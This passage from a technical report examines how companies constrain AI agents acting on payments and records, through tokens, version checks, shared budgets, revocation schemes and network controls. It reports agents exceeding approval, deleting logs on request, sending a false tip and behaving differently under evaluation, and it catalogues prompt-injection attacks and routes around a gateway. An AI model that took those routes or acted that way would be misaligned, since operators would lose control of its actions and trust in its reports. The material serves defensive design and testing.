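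*Txn Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes that the receiving service start the authorisation process by answering a request with a challenge for one operation. The agent's software takes the challenge to an authorisation server, which obtains any required approval and issues a token that describes the approved operation and is valid only for that transaction. An advantage is that the service can decide which details matter. A gateway's developer might forget to include the version of the supplier's entry in an approval, but the register's developers can put it in the challenge.

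### Carrying the original request through a chain of services

The register's public interface may pass the change to a validation program, which passes it to the program that writes to the database. The clerk's identity can get lost on the way, as the engineer's did in Snap's early tests. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a way to keep that information:

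1. The public interface receives the request and checks its access token.
2. It sends the token and the relevant context to a *transaction token service*.
3. That service issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes at most, with the person's identity and the purpose of the transaction. It can also include values from the original request, such as the account number.
4. Every program in the chain verifies this token and passes on the same one.

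If someone compromises the validation program and uses it to change the account number, the database program can detect the difference. This works only if the public interface included the number, since the draft makes such values optional. The database program also can't correct a number that was already wrong when the request arrived.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding fields for agents to an existing kind of token. In the IETF's April 2026 version, `actor` identifies the agent and `principal` identifies the person or system that started it. An agent that works independently may leave `principal` out, so a service that relies on the field needs a rule for requests without it.

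Transaction tokens work within one *trust domain*, which usually means one company's systems. A separate specification covers chains that cross domains. IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), an implementation report from June, lists that specification as approved and waiting for publication.

The table gives the status of each mechanism in late 2026. A working-group draft is one that an IETF group has agreed to develop, while anyone can submit an individual draft.

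| Mechanism | Status |
|---|---|
| HTTP message signatures | Published standard, RFC 9421 (2024) |
| Requesting a token for a named service | Published standard, RFC 8707 (2020) |
| DPoP | Published standard, RFC 9449 (2023) |
| Structured permission details | Published standard, RFC 9396 (2023) |
| Identity chaining across domains | Approved by June 2026, then awaiting publication |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft, with submission for final review planned for December 2026 |
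| Signatures that identify web agents | Working-group draft since September 2026 |
| Agent fields for transaction tokens | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 23 November 2026 |
| Challenge for one transaction | Individual draft, with an expiry date of 27 December 2026 |

### Identity, authority and intent

When the register's logs show a valid signature, a reader may conclude that the clerk wanted the supplier's account changed. That conclusion combines three separate claims about who sent the request, whether the sender was allowed to make it, and whether a person intended this particular change.

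| Evidence | Identity | Authority | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature of a web agent | Someone holds a key published at this address | None | None |
| Access token with DPoP | The sender holds the agent's key | The operations that the token permits | None |
| Transaction token | The person or program named at the start | The scope set at the start | The values in the original request, whoever chose them |
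| Clerk's passkey signature over the displayed change | The clerk's passkey signed | Depends on the clerk's permissions in the register | The clerk confirmed this account number |

Meunier and Major mention that an agent could add a header stating its intent and sign that too. The signature would show only that the agent's software sent the statement, and planted text can influence its content.

A person's name in a token also doesn't prove that the person made the request. In the design by Tulshibagwale and colleagues, an internal program can request a transaction token on behalf of a user it has selected, for instance for a scheduled job. The token is valid even if that user wasn't active at the time.

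Even the passkey signature doesn't show that the clerk is allowed to change bank details without a second person, so the register has to look that up in its own records.

### A valid token and a stale version

Suppose the agent reads the supplier's entry at 9:00, when it is version 12. A tool gateway approves the change to the bank details at 9:05. At 9:20 a colleague finds the invoice suspicious and locks the supplier's bank details, which creates version 13. The agent's request reaches the register at 9:30, with a broad token that is valid until 10:00. The register makes these checks:

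1. The token is genuine, has not expired, names the register as its audience and permits changes to suppliers.
2. The DPoP proof matches the token's key, the method and the address.
3. The signature covers all the required parts, and the hash matches the body.
4. The `If-Match` header contains version 12, but the current version is 13.

The first three checks pass, but the fourth fails, so the register returns "412 Precondition Failed" and changes nothing. There was no reason for the gateway to refuse at 9:05, because the colleague hadn't acted yet.

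The register should compare the version and write the new value in one step. In a database, that can be a single command:

```sql
UPDATE suppliers
SET account = :new_account, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 417 AND version = 12;
```

If the version has changed, the command finds no matching row. Another program can't change the entry between the comparison and the write, so the command closes the check-to-use gap, which a gateway can only shorten. Saltzer and colleagues describe an early example, a storage system called SWALLOW in which every request specified an object and its version. This also let the system recognise a repeated write.

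The register has to require the header, or an agent could leave it out. If the header is missing, the register can reject the request with the HTTP status "428 Precondition Required".

A version check prevents an agent from overwriting a change it hasn't read, but it doesn't check whether the new account is right. After the refusal, the agent may read version 13 and resend the request with `If-Match: "13"`, which will pass the check. The register needs a separate rule that refuses changes to locked entries. If the company requires approval for the change, the refused request should also go back for a new decision. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a queued action.

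### Safeguards in the service's own software

Many services already have controls that predate AI agents and work whatever program sends the request.

**Row-level rules** limit which database records each user may read or change. If the clerk may edit only one branch's suppliers, the database applies that limit to every query, so if the agent submits a command to change every supplier, it changes at most that branch's. This limit is useful because a tool gateway can't easily be used to determine whether a query changes one row or all of them. An administrator can also restrict columns, so that the agent may update phone numbers but not bank accounts.

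These rules work only if the database receives the right identity. If the tool server uses one shared account for everyone, the database can't distinguish the clerk from an intern. Some developers put the user's name in a session setting and base the rules on that, but in PostgreSQL, a common database, a program that can run any query can usually change that setting. PostgreSQL also exempts a table's owner from row-level rules by default, so the tool server shouldn't connect as the owner.

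In *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?*, a consultancy's guide, Stevens (2026) chooses separately which identity each service receives. The document server receives the employee's identity, so the agent can find only what the employee could read. A data warehouse receives the agent's own identity, because the agent's tasks read a fixed set of tables. For email, the agent only proposes a message. After someone approves it, the company's backend sends it with that person's authority, and the mail server can record who approved it. This arrangement makes the backend a valuable target, since anyone who controls it can act as recently active employees.

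**Protected branches** are versions of a project that a code-hosting service won't let anyone change directly. The service accepts a change only after the required tests and reviews. It will refuse a direct push however the agent started it, whereas a local rule that looks for `git push` in a command misses a script that contains it, as in the coding-agent example earlier. The service should also discard an approval when somebody adds new code, to prevent the backdoor attack that Commey found in ZTAC. An agent with an administrator's token may be able to turn the protection off.

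**Second-person approval** is common for changes to bank details. One employee enters the new account and another confirms it. The register must check that two different people acted, not just that two different tokens were used, because an agent that holds tokens for both the clerk and the manager can enter the change as one and approve it as the other.

**Delayed deletion** gives people time to notice a mistake. The service hides a deleted record at once but keeps it for, say, 30 days. The agent's account must not have permission to erase hidden records or shorten the delay. Similarly, the supplier register could wait three days before accepting a new account number and notify the supplier at the email address already on file.

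### Is the receiving service the best place to check?

The register is a better place than any gateway to enforce rules about who may change a record and what state the record must be in. A tool gateway checks only the requests that pass through it, but the register has to process every change to its own records. Its rules therefore apply to the agent's payment tool, a script the agent has written, a colleague the agent has emailed for help and a thief with a stolen token. The register also has the current state of the record.

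But the register doesn't receive the clerk's request or the invoice. Suppose nobody has locked the entry and the clerk has permission to change bank details. The agent's request has a valid token, a valid signature and the current version number. It looks exactly like a request to enter a supplier's real new account. FORGE, the local broker described earlier, could refuse it because the account number came from an untrusted document.

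A single service also has only some of the information needed to detect harm that involves several services. If an agent reads the customer list from a database and posts it on a public forum, each service receives an ordinary request. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it elsewhere. Neither service can enforce that limit without information about where the text came from or where it is going.

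The service that receives a confidential email may belong to the attacker. The harm occurs when the message arrives, so the last useful check is at the company's own outgoing mail server.

Outside services may not offer the controls that a company needs. The company can add a rule to its own supplier register, but it can't make its bank accept message signatures or make a software supplier issue narrower tokens. Many services offer only one key with full access, so the company has to put the missing limits in a gateway or a credential broker. Services also write their rules mainly to protect themselves. A shop has little reason to refuse an order just because it is ten times larger than the customer's usual one.

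The file-transfer example suggests how to supply some of what the receiving service lacks. Computer B sends its checksum back to A, which has the original and can help check the copy. Similarly, before making a transfer, a bank can show the clerk the payee and account number in the bank's own app, as long as the agent can't control the app. The clerk still needs a reliable number to compare with. When the change is to the register itself, the old entry can't confirm the new account, so somebody should phone the supplier, using a phone number known before the invoice arrived.

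## Do the checks still hold across retries, several agents and withdrawn permission?

A company can still pay twice or write to the wrong person even with a correct check at every point on the way to the bank. Each check covers one request at one component, but the clerk's limits, such as one recipient or a total budget, apply to the whole task.

### A narrow approval that becomes a broad credential

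In the example from Zhou and Zhang described earlier, permission to send one summary to one recipient became a token for sending any mail. Planted text could then get the agent to use that token to send the summary to someone else.

The table applies their condition for a faithful translation to this case:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| P | The approved policy | "Send S to Alice" |
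| M(P) | The credentials and checks that implement it | A token that permits sending mail |
| E(M(P)) | All the concrete effects that those controls allow | Every message the mail service would accept with this token |
| α | A translation of concrete effects into the policy's terms | Turns a mail request into "send S to Bob" |
| ⟦P⟧ | The set of effects that the policy permits | Only "send S to Alice" |
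| ⊆ | Everything on the left is also on the right | False, because "send S to Bob" is only on the left |

The condition fails even if the agent has only ever written to Alice, because it concerns what the controls allow. A system that blocks all email would satisfy the condition.

The translation α can leave out a disclosure. For example, if the agent sends S to a mailing list that includes Alice and Bob, α might translate the call as "send S to Alice" and omit Bob. Software can check the condition automatically if α covers every resource a call might reach, the agent cannot bypass the controls, and the policy and tool descriptions use a restricted language such as Datalog, which FORGE uses.

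To fix the problem in the example, the company could put the recipient and a hash of the summary into the token, if the mail service can enforce them. Otherwise, a broker has to check both before it uses the broad token.

### Effect contracts

To apply the condition, the checking software needs to know what each tool can do. Zhou and Zhang suggest *effect contracts*, which list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, the recipients, and the changes it may make in outside systems. A contract for a mail tool might look like this:

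```yaml
tool: send_mail
version: 3
reads:   attachments named in the call
sends:   message and attachments
to:      addresses named in the call
changes: adds a copy to the sender's "sent" folder
```

Suppose the tool's developer starts sending every attachment to an outside virus-scanning company, and nobody updates the contract. Under the contract, only Alice would receive the summary, so the gateway allows the call, but the scanning company gets a copy too. Pinning the tool's description wouldn't detect the change. A contract that lists effects the tool can't produce makes the gateway block permitted work.

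Zhou and Zhang propose, as a direction for research, looking for such changes by comparing code, developers' descriptions and network traffic between versions, and marking uncertain effects in the contract. They do not test how many effects this would miss. A company that runs its own tool servers could start by reviewing a tool whenever the company's egress proxy detects traffic from it to a new destination.

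### Two agents and one budget

Some limits apply to several actions together. Suppose two agents share a €500 budget and each has a €480 invoice to pay. Each agent's gateway reads the recorded total, adds the new payment and allows it if the result is at most €500. The following order of events defeats the check:

| Step | Event | Recorded total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway A reads the total | €0 |
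| 2 | Gateway B reads the total | €0 |
| 3 | Gateway A calculates €0 + €480 and allows its payment | €0 |
| 4 | Gateway B calculates €0 + €480 and allows its payment | €0 |
| 5 | The bank books A's payment, and gateway A records its result | €480 |
| 6 | The bank books B's payment, and gateway B records its result | €480 |

The company has spent €960, but its budget record still shows €480 because gateway B calculated the new total from the figure it read in step 2. Anyone who checks only that record will think the limit held.

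The repair is to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible step, before the payment goes out. In a database, one command can do both (amounts in cents):

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 48000
WHERE id = 'supplier-invoices'
  AND spent + reserved + 48000 <= 50000;
```

If gateway A's command runs first, it reserves €480. Gateway B's command then changes nothing because another €480 would exceed the limit, so gateway B refuses the payment. When the bank confirms A's payment, gateway A moves the €480 from `reserved` to `spent`.

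Both gateways need to reach the same database for this. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that no protocol removes the need for contact. If two agents lose contact, neither can tell whether the other has spent the shared money, so keeping it available to both risks overspending. The company can divide the budget in advance, but with €250 each, neither agent can pay a €480 invoice.

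Delegation can also cause the same money to be counted more than once. Suppose both agents pass work to a third, and each includes a reference to the same €500. If the third agent's software adds the two references together, it will count €1,000. In the design by Zhu and Wang, transferring budget to another agent removes it from the sender in the same step. When the price isn't known in advance, the agent's software has to reserve the highest possible charge.

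### Retries and changed plans

Suppose gateway A sends the €480 payment and gets no answer within 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have booked the payment but its reply was lost. A retry could pay the supplier twice, but without one the supplier may get nothing.

An *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same across all attempts at one operation, makes the retry safe:

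1. Before the first attempt, the gateway creates the key and saves it with the payment details.
2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The bank stores the key together with the result.
4. If the gateway retries, it sends the same key. If the bank has already processed the payment, it recognises the key and doesn't pay again.

The gateway has to save the key before sending anything. Otherwise it might crash, restart and create a new key for the same payment.

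This works for conventional programs, which repeat the same request. An agent that learns of a timeout may make a new plan, as Zhou and Zhang point out. It might split the payment into two of €240, or pay by card instead of bank transfer. The new requests get new keys, and the bank has no reason to connect them with the original request.

Single-use tokens don't solve this problem either, because an agent can repeat an action the user approved only once by getting a fresh token each time. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this *semantic replay*. The issuer can prevent it by keeping a lasting record of the approved action, the user's confirmation and the number of uses left. In the paper's tests, duplicate requests were stopped both by its own system, CapLease, and by an ordinary server ledger with the same record, so the record matters more than the kind of token.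 The receiving service still has to recognise repeats to prevent duplicate effects.

The reservation from the previous example also helps here, because while €480 of the €500 budget is reserved, only €20 is available and the gateway refuses both €240 payments. With a budget of €5,000, it would allow them. The company therefore also needs a limit on the invoice itself, such as €480 in total for invoice 2291, whichever tool or agent pays it.

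### Money reserved for a payment that may have happened

The reservation stops protecting the company if software releases it after a timeout. Zhu and Wang give an example in which a task may make two paid calls, and a coordinator allots one each to agents A and B:

1. B makes its call.
2. A sends its call, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator stops waiting, assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget.
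4. B receives that allowance and makes another call.
5. A's original call goes through after all.

The agents have made three calls with permission for two, although every allocation looked correct when the coordinator made it.

In Zhu and Wang's design, the passing of time never releases an allowance. The system puts the amount in quarantine until it has authenticated evidence of what happened, or until the company writes the amount off. Every unit of the budget is always in exactly one category:

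available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

"In transit" means on its way from one agent to another, "committed" means spent, and "forfeited" means written off. After the timeout on the €480 payment, the figures are

20 + 0 + 0 + 480 + 0 + 0 = 500

If the bank confirms the payment, the €480 moves to "committed". It returns to "available" only if the bank proves that the payment didn't happen and guarantees that it will reject the request if it arrives late. A reply of "no such payment" isn't enough, because the request may still be waiting in a queue.

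This rule can block useful work for a long time, a problem Zhou and Zhang list as unsolved. Somebody can phone the bank about a single €480 invoice, but when there are thousands of tool calls that cost a cent each, writing off the doubtful ones is probably cheaper than investigating them.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with a model checker, a second program that explores possible orders of events, and two processes that shared a small database and crashed at chosen moments. Spending stayed within the budget in every case they tried, and the tests detected a deliberately faulty version that refunded money after a timeout. But they used no real payment provider. The proofs assume that every payment passes through the gateway and that the evidence about its outcome is reliable, so they don't cover a bank that can't report what happened to a request.

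### Bounded Agents and forbidden combinations

Budgets limit quantities, but an agent can also do harm by combining permitted actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing an outsider. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a system that sorts tools into action types and records which types are used in each session. A policy lists pairs of types that may not occur in the same session, and a gateway refuses any action that would complete a pair. The gateway can also refuse longer sequences, such as reading a document, copying it to a file and sending the file to a colleague.

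When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's limits with those of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted action types, D the permitted data classes and X the forbidden pairs. The second agent gets only the permissions that appear in both sets, but must obey every prohibition in either.

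The system also keeps budgets, such as a limit on the number of irreversible effects, and deducts from them before each action runs. In one test, it blocked the third transfer when the maximum was two. Muruaga proves that no agent's reach can exceed that of the agent that delegated to it. The theorem would still hold if two agents with the same delegator each received the whole remaining budget, so enforcing a shared limit also requires both agents to draw on the same counter.

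InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on tool-using agents, includes 544 attempts to steal data. None succeeded against a complete list of forbidden pairs, but 39.9% succeeded when one pair was missing. The 39.9% figure is the better guide for a company that can't be sure its list is complete. Even with the complete list, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded.

Muruaga also inserted attack calls directly into AgentDojo sessions to simulate an attacker who fully controlled the model. No attempt to send data or money out succeeded. Destructive attacks succeeded 4.0% of the time, down from 38.6%, and attacks that altered things such as calendar entries succeeded 12.1% of the time, down from 90.5%. In separate tests of ordinary work with attacks present, the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions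 and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

The guarantee about combinations requires a complete list of forbidden pairs and a gateway that decides on one action at a time. It also covers only one session, so an agent that reads a document in one session and emails it in another gets past the check. Forbidding pairs doesn't prevent the invoice attack, because the clerk's task requires both reading an invoice and making a payment. To stop the payment to the attacker's account, the company would have to list the permitted accounts as resources.

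### Withdrawing permission at different stages

Suppose the clerk becomes suspicious and withdraws the agent's permission to pay. What this achieves depends on how far the payment has got:

| Stage | What revocation does | What it leaves to do |
|---|---|---|
| Before submission | Stops the payment, if the gateway checks the current state of the grant | Revoke permission from any agents that received part of the task |
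| After submission, outcome unknown | Blocks a retry, but the original payment may still go through | Ask the bank to cancel or report the outcome, and keep the money reserved |
| After delivery | Has no effect on this payment | Ask for the money back |

Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system record which version of the grant authorised each request. If the clerk withdraws version 1 and later issues version 2, the gateway can detect that a queued payment relies on the old version.

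Revoking access to the supplier register stops future reads, but the agent may already have copied an entry into its notes or given it to another agent. The company needs separate controls on those copies.

### VERA and agents with several sources of authority

Permission is harder to withdraw when agents delegate. Suppose a manager authorises an invoice agent and an expenses agent, both of which delegate to a shared payment agent. The payment agent delegates to a currency agent at another company. If the manager withdraws only the invoice agent's delegation, the payment agent should keep working for the expenses agent.

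Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, draw the delegations as a graph G, in which each *edge* e is one delegation. They define the set of agents that should lose authority when someone revokes e as

T(e, G) = reach(G) ∖ reach(G ∖ {e})

Here reach(G) is the set of agents that have a chain of valid delegations from a trusted starting point, in this case the manager. The sign ∖ means "without". In the example, every agent still has such a chain after the revocation, so T is empty. If there were no expenses agent, T would contain both the payment agent and the currency agent.

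Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation would shut down the shared payment agent unnecessarily, while covering only the company's own agents would miss the currency agent.

Revoking several delegations at once requires calculating T for all of them together. Suppose the manager withdraws both delegations to the payment agent. Calculating T separately for each one gives an empty set both times, because each calculation treats the other delegation as still valid. But withdrawing both leaves the payment and currency agents without authority. In random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of such cases.

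Liu and colleagues tested VERA on recorded runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems. In 320 cases where an agent had another source of authority, VERA always kept the agent active, while revoking everything below the delegation always shut it down. They ran each set-up 20 times, so there were probably only about 16 different cases. VERA's definition requires it to keep these agents active, so the test mainly shows that the software follows the definition.

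Under that definition, one surviving chain is enough. This is unsuitable for a payment that two managers must approve, because withdrawing either approval should stop the payment. If the manager revokes a delegation because the payment agent has misbehaved, VERA still leaves that agent active through the expenses agent, so the manager has to revoke every delegation to it.

VERA calculates who loses authority when permission is withdrawn, but it doesn't send notice of the withdrawal. Liu and colleagues suggest planning for the number of actions an agent can take before that notice arrives, v(TTL + δ), where v is the agent's rate of action, TTL is how long a gateway relies on a stored permission, and δ is the delivery delay. At two payments a minute, with permissions stored for five minutes and a one-minute delay, the agent could make 12 more payments.

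### SAGA and the registry it has to trust

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) limits that interval for messages between agents. A central registry, the *Provider*, stores each agent's policy on who may contact it and how often they may request access. When the clerk's agent wants to contact a supplier's agent, the Provider checks the supplier's policy and issues a one-time key. The two agents use the key to set up a token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and then communicate directly.

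If the supplier blocks the clerk's agent, the Provider issues no more keys, but the agent may still have a valid token. If the token's quota is ten requests, the agent could send up to ten more before the token expires. Syros and colleagues write at one point that removing an agent from the contact policy also ends its use of the token. But the check they specify for each request covers only the token's holder, expiry time and quota. To stop those requests, the supplier's agent would therefore also have to delete its record of the token.

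SAGA blocked seven of the eight kinds of attack tested, including the use of expired or stolen tokens and contact that the policy forbids. In the eighth, the attacker had a valid token and could use it until it ran out. SAGA added about 0.17 seconds to tasks that took between 28 seconds and six minutes. Its quotas count messages, so they don't limit how much money an agent can spend through another agent.

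SAGA assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) describes what an attacker inside the Provider could do. The attacker could silently discard a request to deactivate an agent, so a user who tries to block a dangerous agent might wrongly believe that the block had worked. The attacker could also hand out extra keys or alter the counters that enforce the limits.

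The strongest defence runs several copies of the Provider and requires enough of them to agree on every operation. Its capacity for the most common requests is only about 1% of ordinary SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs keeps about 95% of the original capacity, and sending test requests to check its answers keeps about 85%, but both detect misbehaviour rather than prevent it. Laws and colleagues also propose using the replicated version only for the agents with the most authority. A company could use it for payment agents and keep calendar agents on the ordinary version.

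## How can an operator tell that no effect goes around the gateway?

A budget or a revoked grant restrains an agent only if the agent's requests reach the component that enforces it. One forgotten bank token or open network route would let payments bypass the gateway at the clerk's company, and nothing at the gateway would reveal it. Complete mediation means that every route to an effect passes through the gateway, so the company has to search for routes that don't.

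The Kubernetes design by Podala Narasimha requires every action to pass a gateway or Kubernetes' own checks, even if an attacker fully controls the agent. Suppose the company runs the invoice agent on this design and adds a tool server for payments. The agents, the gateway, the tool servers and the sandboxes for generated code each get their own *namespace*, a section of the cluster with its own rules.

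### Listing the routes

To look for routes around the gateway, the company can start from an effect, such as money leaving the account, and list the programs and people that can cause it. It can then work out which of them the agent can influence. The company's list of approved tools is a poorer starting point, because it contains only the routes that somebody meant to create.

| Route | How the agent could use it | Control |
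|---|---|---|
| Network | A script connects straight to the bank | Refuse all outgoing connections except listed ones |
| Name lookups | A script puts company data into the host names it looks up | Answer lookups only for listed names |
| Files | The agent adds a payment to a file that another program sends to the bank each night | Keep the agent out of that folder |
| Local services | A script calls Kubernetes' control interface, or a service that hands out cloud credentials | Block the connection and remove the agent's credentials |
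| Other agents | The agent asks a purchasing agent to pay | Send messages between agents through the gateway, and check the resulting payment too |
| People | The agent emails a colleague and asks for a transfer | Have the colleague check the account against the supplier register |
| Model provider | Everything in the agent's context goes to the provider | Keep secrets out of the context |

Software can't stop effects from going around the gateway through colleagues or the model provider. Podala Narasimha lists the model provider among the remaining risks because the agent can't work without it.

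Tool servers need their own entries in the list of routes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber agencies, warns that tools may act outside the area an operator monitors. Once the payment server receives a call, it can contact any destination that its own network rules allow. The guidance also recommends regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running. An unregistered agent probably has routes that are missing from the list.

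### Removing credentials

Kubernetes normally gives every program a token for its control interface. Podala Narasimha turns this off for programs that don't call the interface and leaves the credentials with the tool servers. The agent's cloud account can only run the language model. The team that manages the cluster chooses the agent's cloud account, so an agent that can edit settings in its own namespace can't switch to a more powerful one.

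The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and logged-in sessions when they estimate how much damage an agent could do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. For the invoice agent, the count includes the browser window where the clerk is still logged in to the bank.

Deleting the agent's copy of a key isn't enough, because any other copy still works until the issuer revokes the key. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* describes an October 2026 leak at OpenCode, whose hosted service stored users' keys for outside model providers. Some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. So when the company moves its bank token into a credential broker, it should have the bank issue a new token and cancel the old one.

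### Refusing traffic by default

In August 2026 the NCSC recommended that operators block network connections by default where possible. In October three US agencies, NIST, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include strict lists of permitted destinations, which agents reach through a monitored gateway.

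Podala Narasimha's rule for outgoing traffic from agents amounts to this:

```text
allow   name lookups, for any name   (port 53)
allow   the agent gateway            (port 8080)
allow   the model provider's host    (port 443)
refuse  everything else
```

The agent can't connect to the bank, the internet in general or Kubernetes' control interface. But a lookup for a name in an attacker's domain normally reaches the attacker's name server, so letting the agent look up any name leaves a narrow channel for leaking data. The company should restrict lookups to the few names the agent needs.

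The rule also applies only to programs with the label `agent`, so it doesn't cover a helper program that a colleague installs without that label. The company therefore also needs a rule that refuses all traffic in the namespace. Podala Narasimha recommends starting with this rule.

Enforcing the same list of host names takes different software on different clouds. Amazon's built-in network rules for Kubernetes can't filter by host name, so an operator there has to install other network software or force traffic through a proxy. Google's rules can, but they support only up to 50 IP addresses per host name.

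### Making the gateway the only accepted caller

The payment server needs a matching rule for incoming traffic, in case the agent can reach it through some other program. Podala Narasimha's design also refuses incoming connections by default and uses *mutual TLS*, in which both sides of a connection present certificates. The payment server must accept only the gateway's certificate. If it accepts any valid certificate from the company, the agent can present its own and skip the gateway.

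The company may be able to get its bank to accept payment requests only from the payment server, but it has no such influence over most public websites. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that had made changes in a gym's booking system without its user's approval. The assistant reserved classes outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't undo. The gym's system accepted the changes, so only a control on the assistant's side could have enforced the need for the user's approval.

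### Probing the routes that should be closed

A rule in a settings file may not be in force. Kubernetes, for example, accepts a standard network policy even if the installed network software ignores such policies.

Four AI laboratories made roughly 30 disclosures in 2026 of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder. The piece says about half the incidents reached an outside party. Anthropic's test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner. A harmless connection test before the first run would probably have revealed that connection.

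For each route that should be closed, the company can run a probe like this:

1. Set up a harmless target, such as a web server that only records requests.
2. Send the probe from a machine that is allowed to reach the target. If this step is left out, a typing error in the address will look like a successful block.
3. Send the same probe with a new code in it from the agent's own container and user account. An administrator's laptop may be subject to different rules.
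4. Look for the code in the target's records. An error message on the agent's side isn't enough, because a request can arrive even if the reply gets lost.
5. Note which component refused the probe.

The last step matters when several controls cover one route, since a working control can hide a broken one. Podala Narasimha proposes switching off the upper layers and confirming that the lower layer alone prevents the harm, but reports no results.

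Such a test could use the rule against reducing a program to zero copies. In a test cluster, the company turns off the gateway's version of the rule and has the agent request zero copies of a dummy program. Kubernetes should refuse the request. If the tool server's account is outside the `agents` group that the sample rule covers, the dummy program will stop, revealing the gap without harming anything.

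Ordinary scripts should send most of the probes, because a model may never try a particular route. Agents can still find routes that people miss. The US practices tell operators to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get past its safeguards. The Directorate also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so an agent's failure to find a route is weak evidence that none exists.

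The company should repeat the probes whenever it adds a tool, shares a folder, edits a network rule or upgrades the cluster. A new model may also find an existing route that the old model missed. Running the probes every night as well would catch unannounced changes by other teams.

### Successful attacks and possible effects

If the company runs 300 simulated attacks on the invoice agent and none succeeds, it has still learned nothing about routes that nobody tried. Anderson's tiger teams had the same limitation.

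Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover both what agents did and which unauthorised effects remain possible. In set notation, the company needs to find

U = R ∖ P

where R is the set of effects that the agent could cause with its credentials and routes, and P is the set of effects that the company permits.

Suppose an old bank token is still in a settings file that the agent can read, and the agent can reach the bank through a forgotten proxy. If no simulated attack uses this route, the attack success rate is zero, but U contains payments of any amount to any account, up to the bank's own limits. Revoking the token removes those payments from U but leaves the attack success rate at zero.

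U doesn't show how likely each effect is, so attack tests are still useful for deciding what to fix first. The company also can't list R completely, because an undiscovered flaw in the sandbox or the policy engine could add effects to it.

If U is still too large after the obvious repairs, the company can give the agent a smaller job. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice seems to rule out letting the invoice agent pay on its own, though the agent could still prepare payments for the clerk to send.

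### What logs can prove

The gateway's log can show that a payment request arrived, what the gateway decided and whether it forwarded the request. If a script pays through the bank directly, the log looks the same as if no payment had been made.

To find such a payment, the company has to compare the gateway's log with records made elsewhere:

B = L_bank ∖ L_gateway

An operator can compare the agent payments that the bank booked with those that the gateway recorded as approved. A payment that appears only in the bank's records either went around the gateway or went through it without being logged. The two records need a shared identifier, because two €480 payments on the same day could otherwise be mistaken for one. Podala Narasimha attaches one identifier to a task from the first request through to Kubernetes' own log of changes, so an operator can make the same comparison there.

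An empty B doesn't rule out a leak to an attacker's server, because the company can't obtain that server's log. The best evidence in that case is a record of connections at the network boundary, which another component should keep.

TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of its own actions as an unverified claim and relying instead on the receiving system's log. It also reports that one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip, which went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days could not investigate a case like that.

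The agent also must not be able to alter the logs. The six agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to the whole file system. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

According to Lebanon24, the US practices call for tamper-resistant logs with reliable timestamps, and for keeping a record of refused actions. Refusals are worth keeping because a sudden increase in them can be an early sign of an attack. One common way to make tampering visible is to chain the entries:

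hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

H is again a hash function. Each hash depends on every earlier entry, so changing or removing an old entry changes all the hashes after it. Someone who controls the gateway could recompute the whole chain, so the company should regularly copy the latest hash to another system. The chain also can't show that an entry is missing if the gateway never wrote it.

### When the gateway fails

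A gateway that allows the wrong actions is harder to notice than one that has stopped working, because payments still go through.

| Failure | What happens to payments | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway is down | They stop, if the agent has no other route | A manual procedure for staff |
| The policy engine doesn't answer | They stop if the gateway fails closed, and pass if it fails open | Switch the engine off in a test and send a probe |
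| The gateway reuses an old decision | They pass after the clerk has withdrawn permission | Decide again for every call |
| A rule exists but isn't active | Forbidden payments pass | Regularly send a payment that the gateway must refuse |
| An attacker controls the gateway | Any payment that the bank accepts can pass, and the log may be false | Limits and records at the bank |

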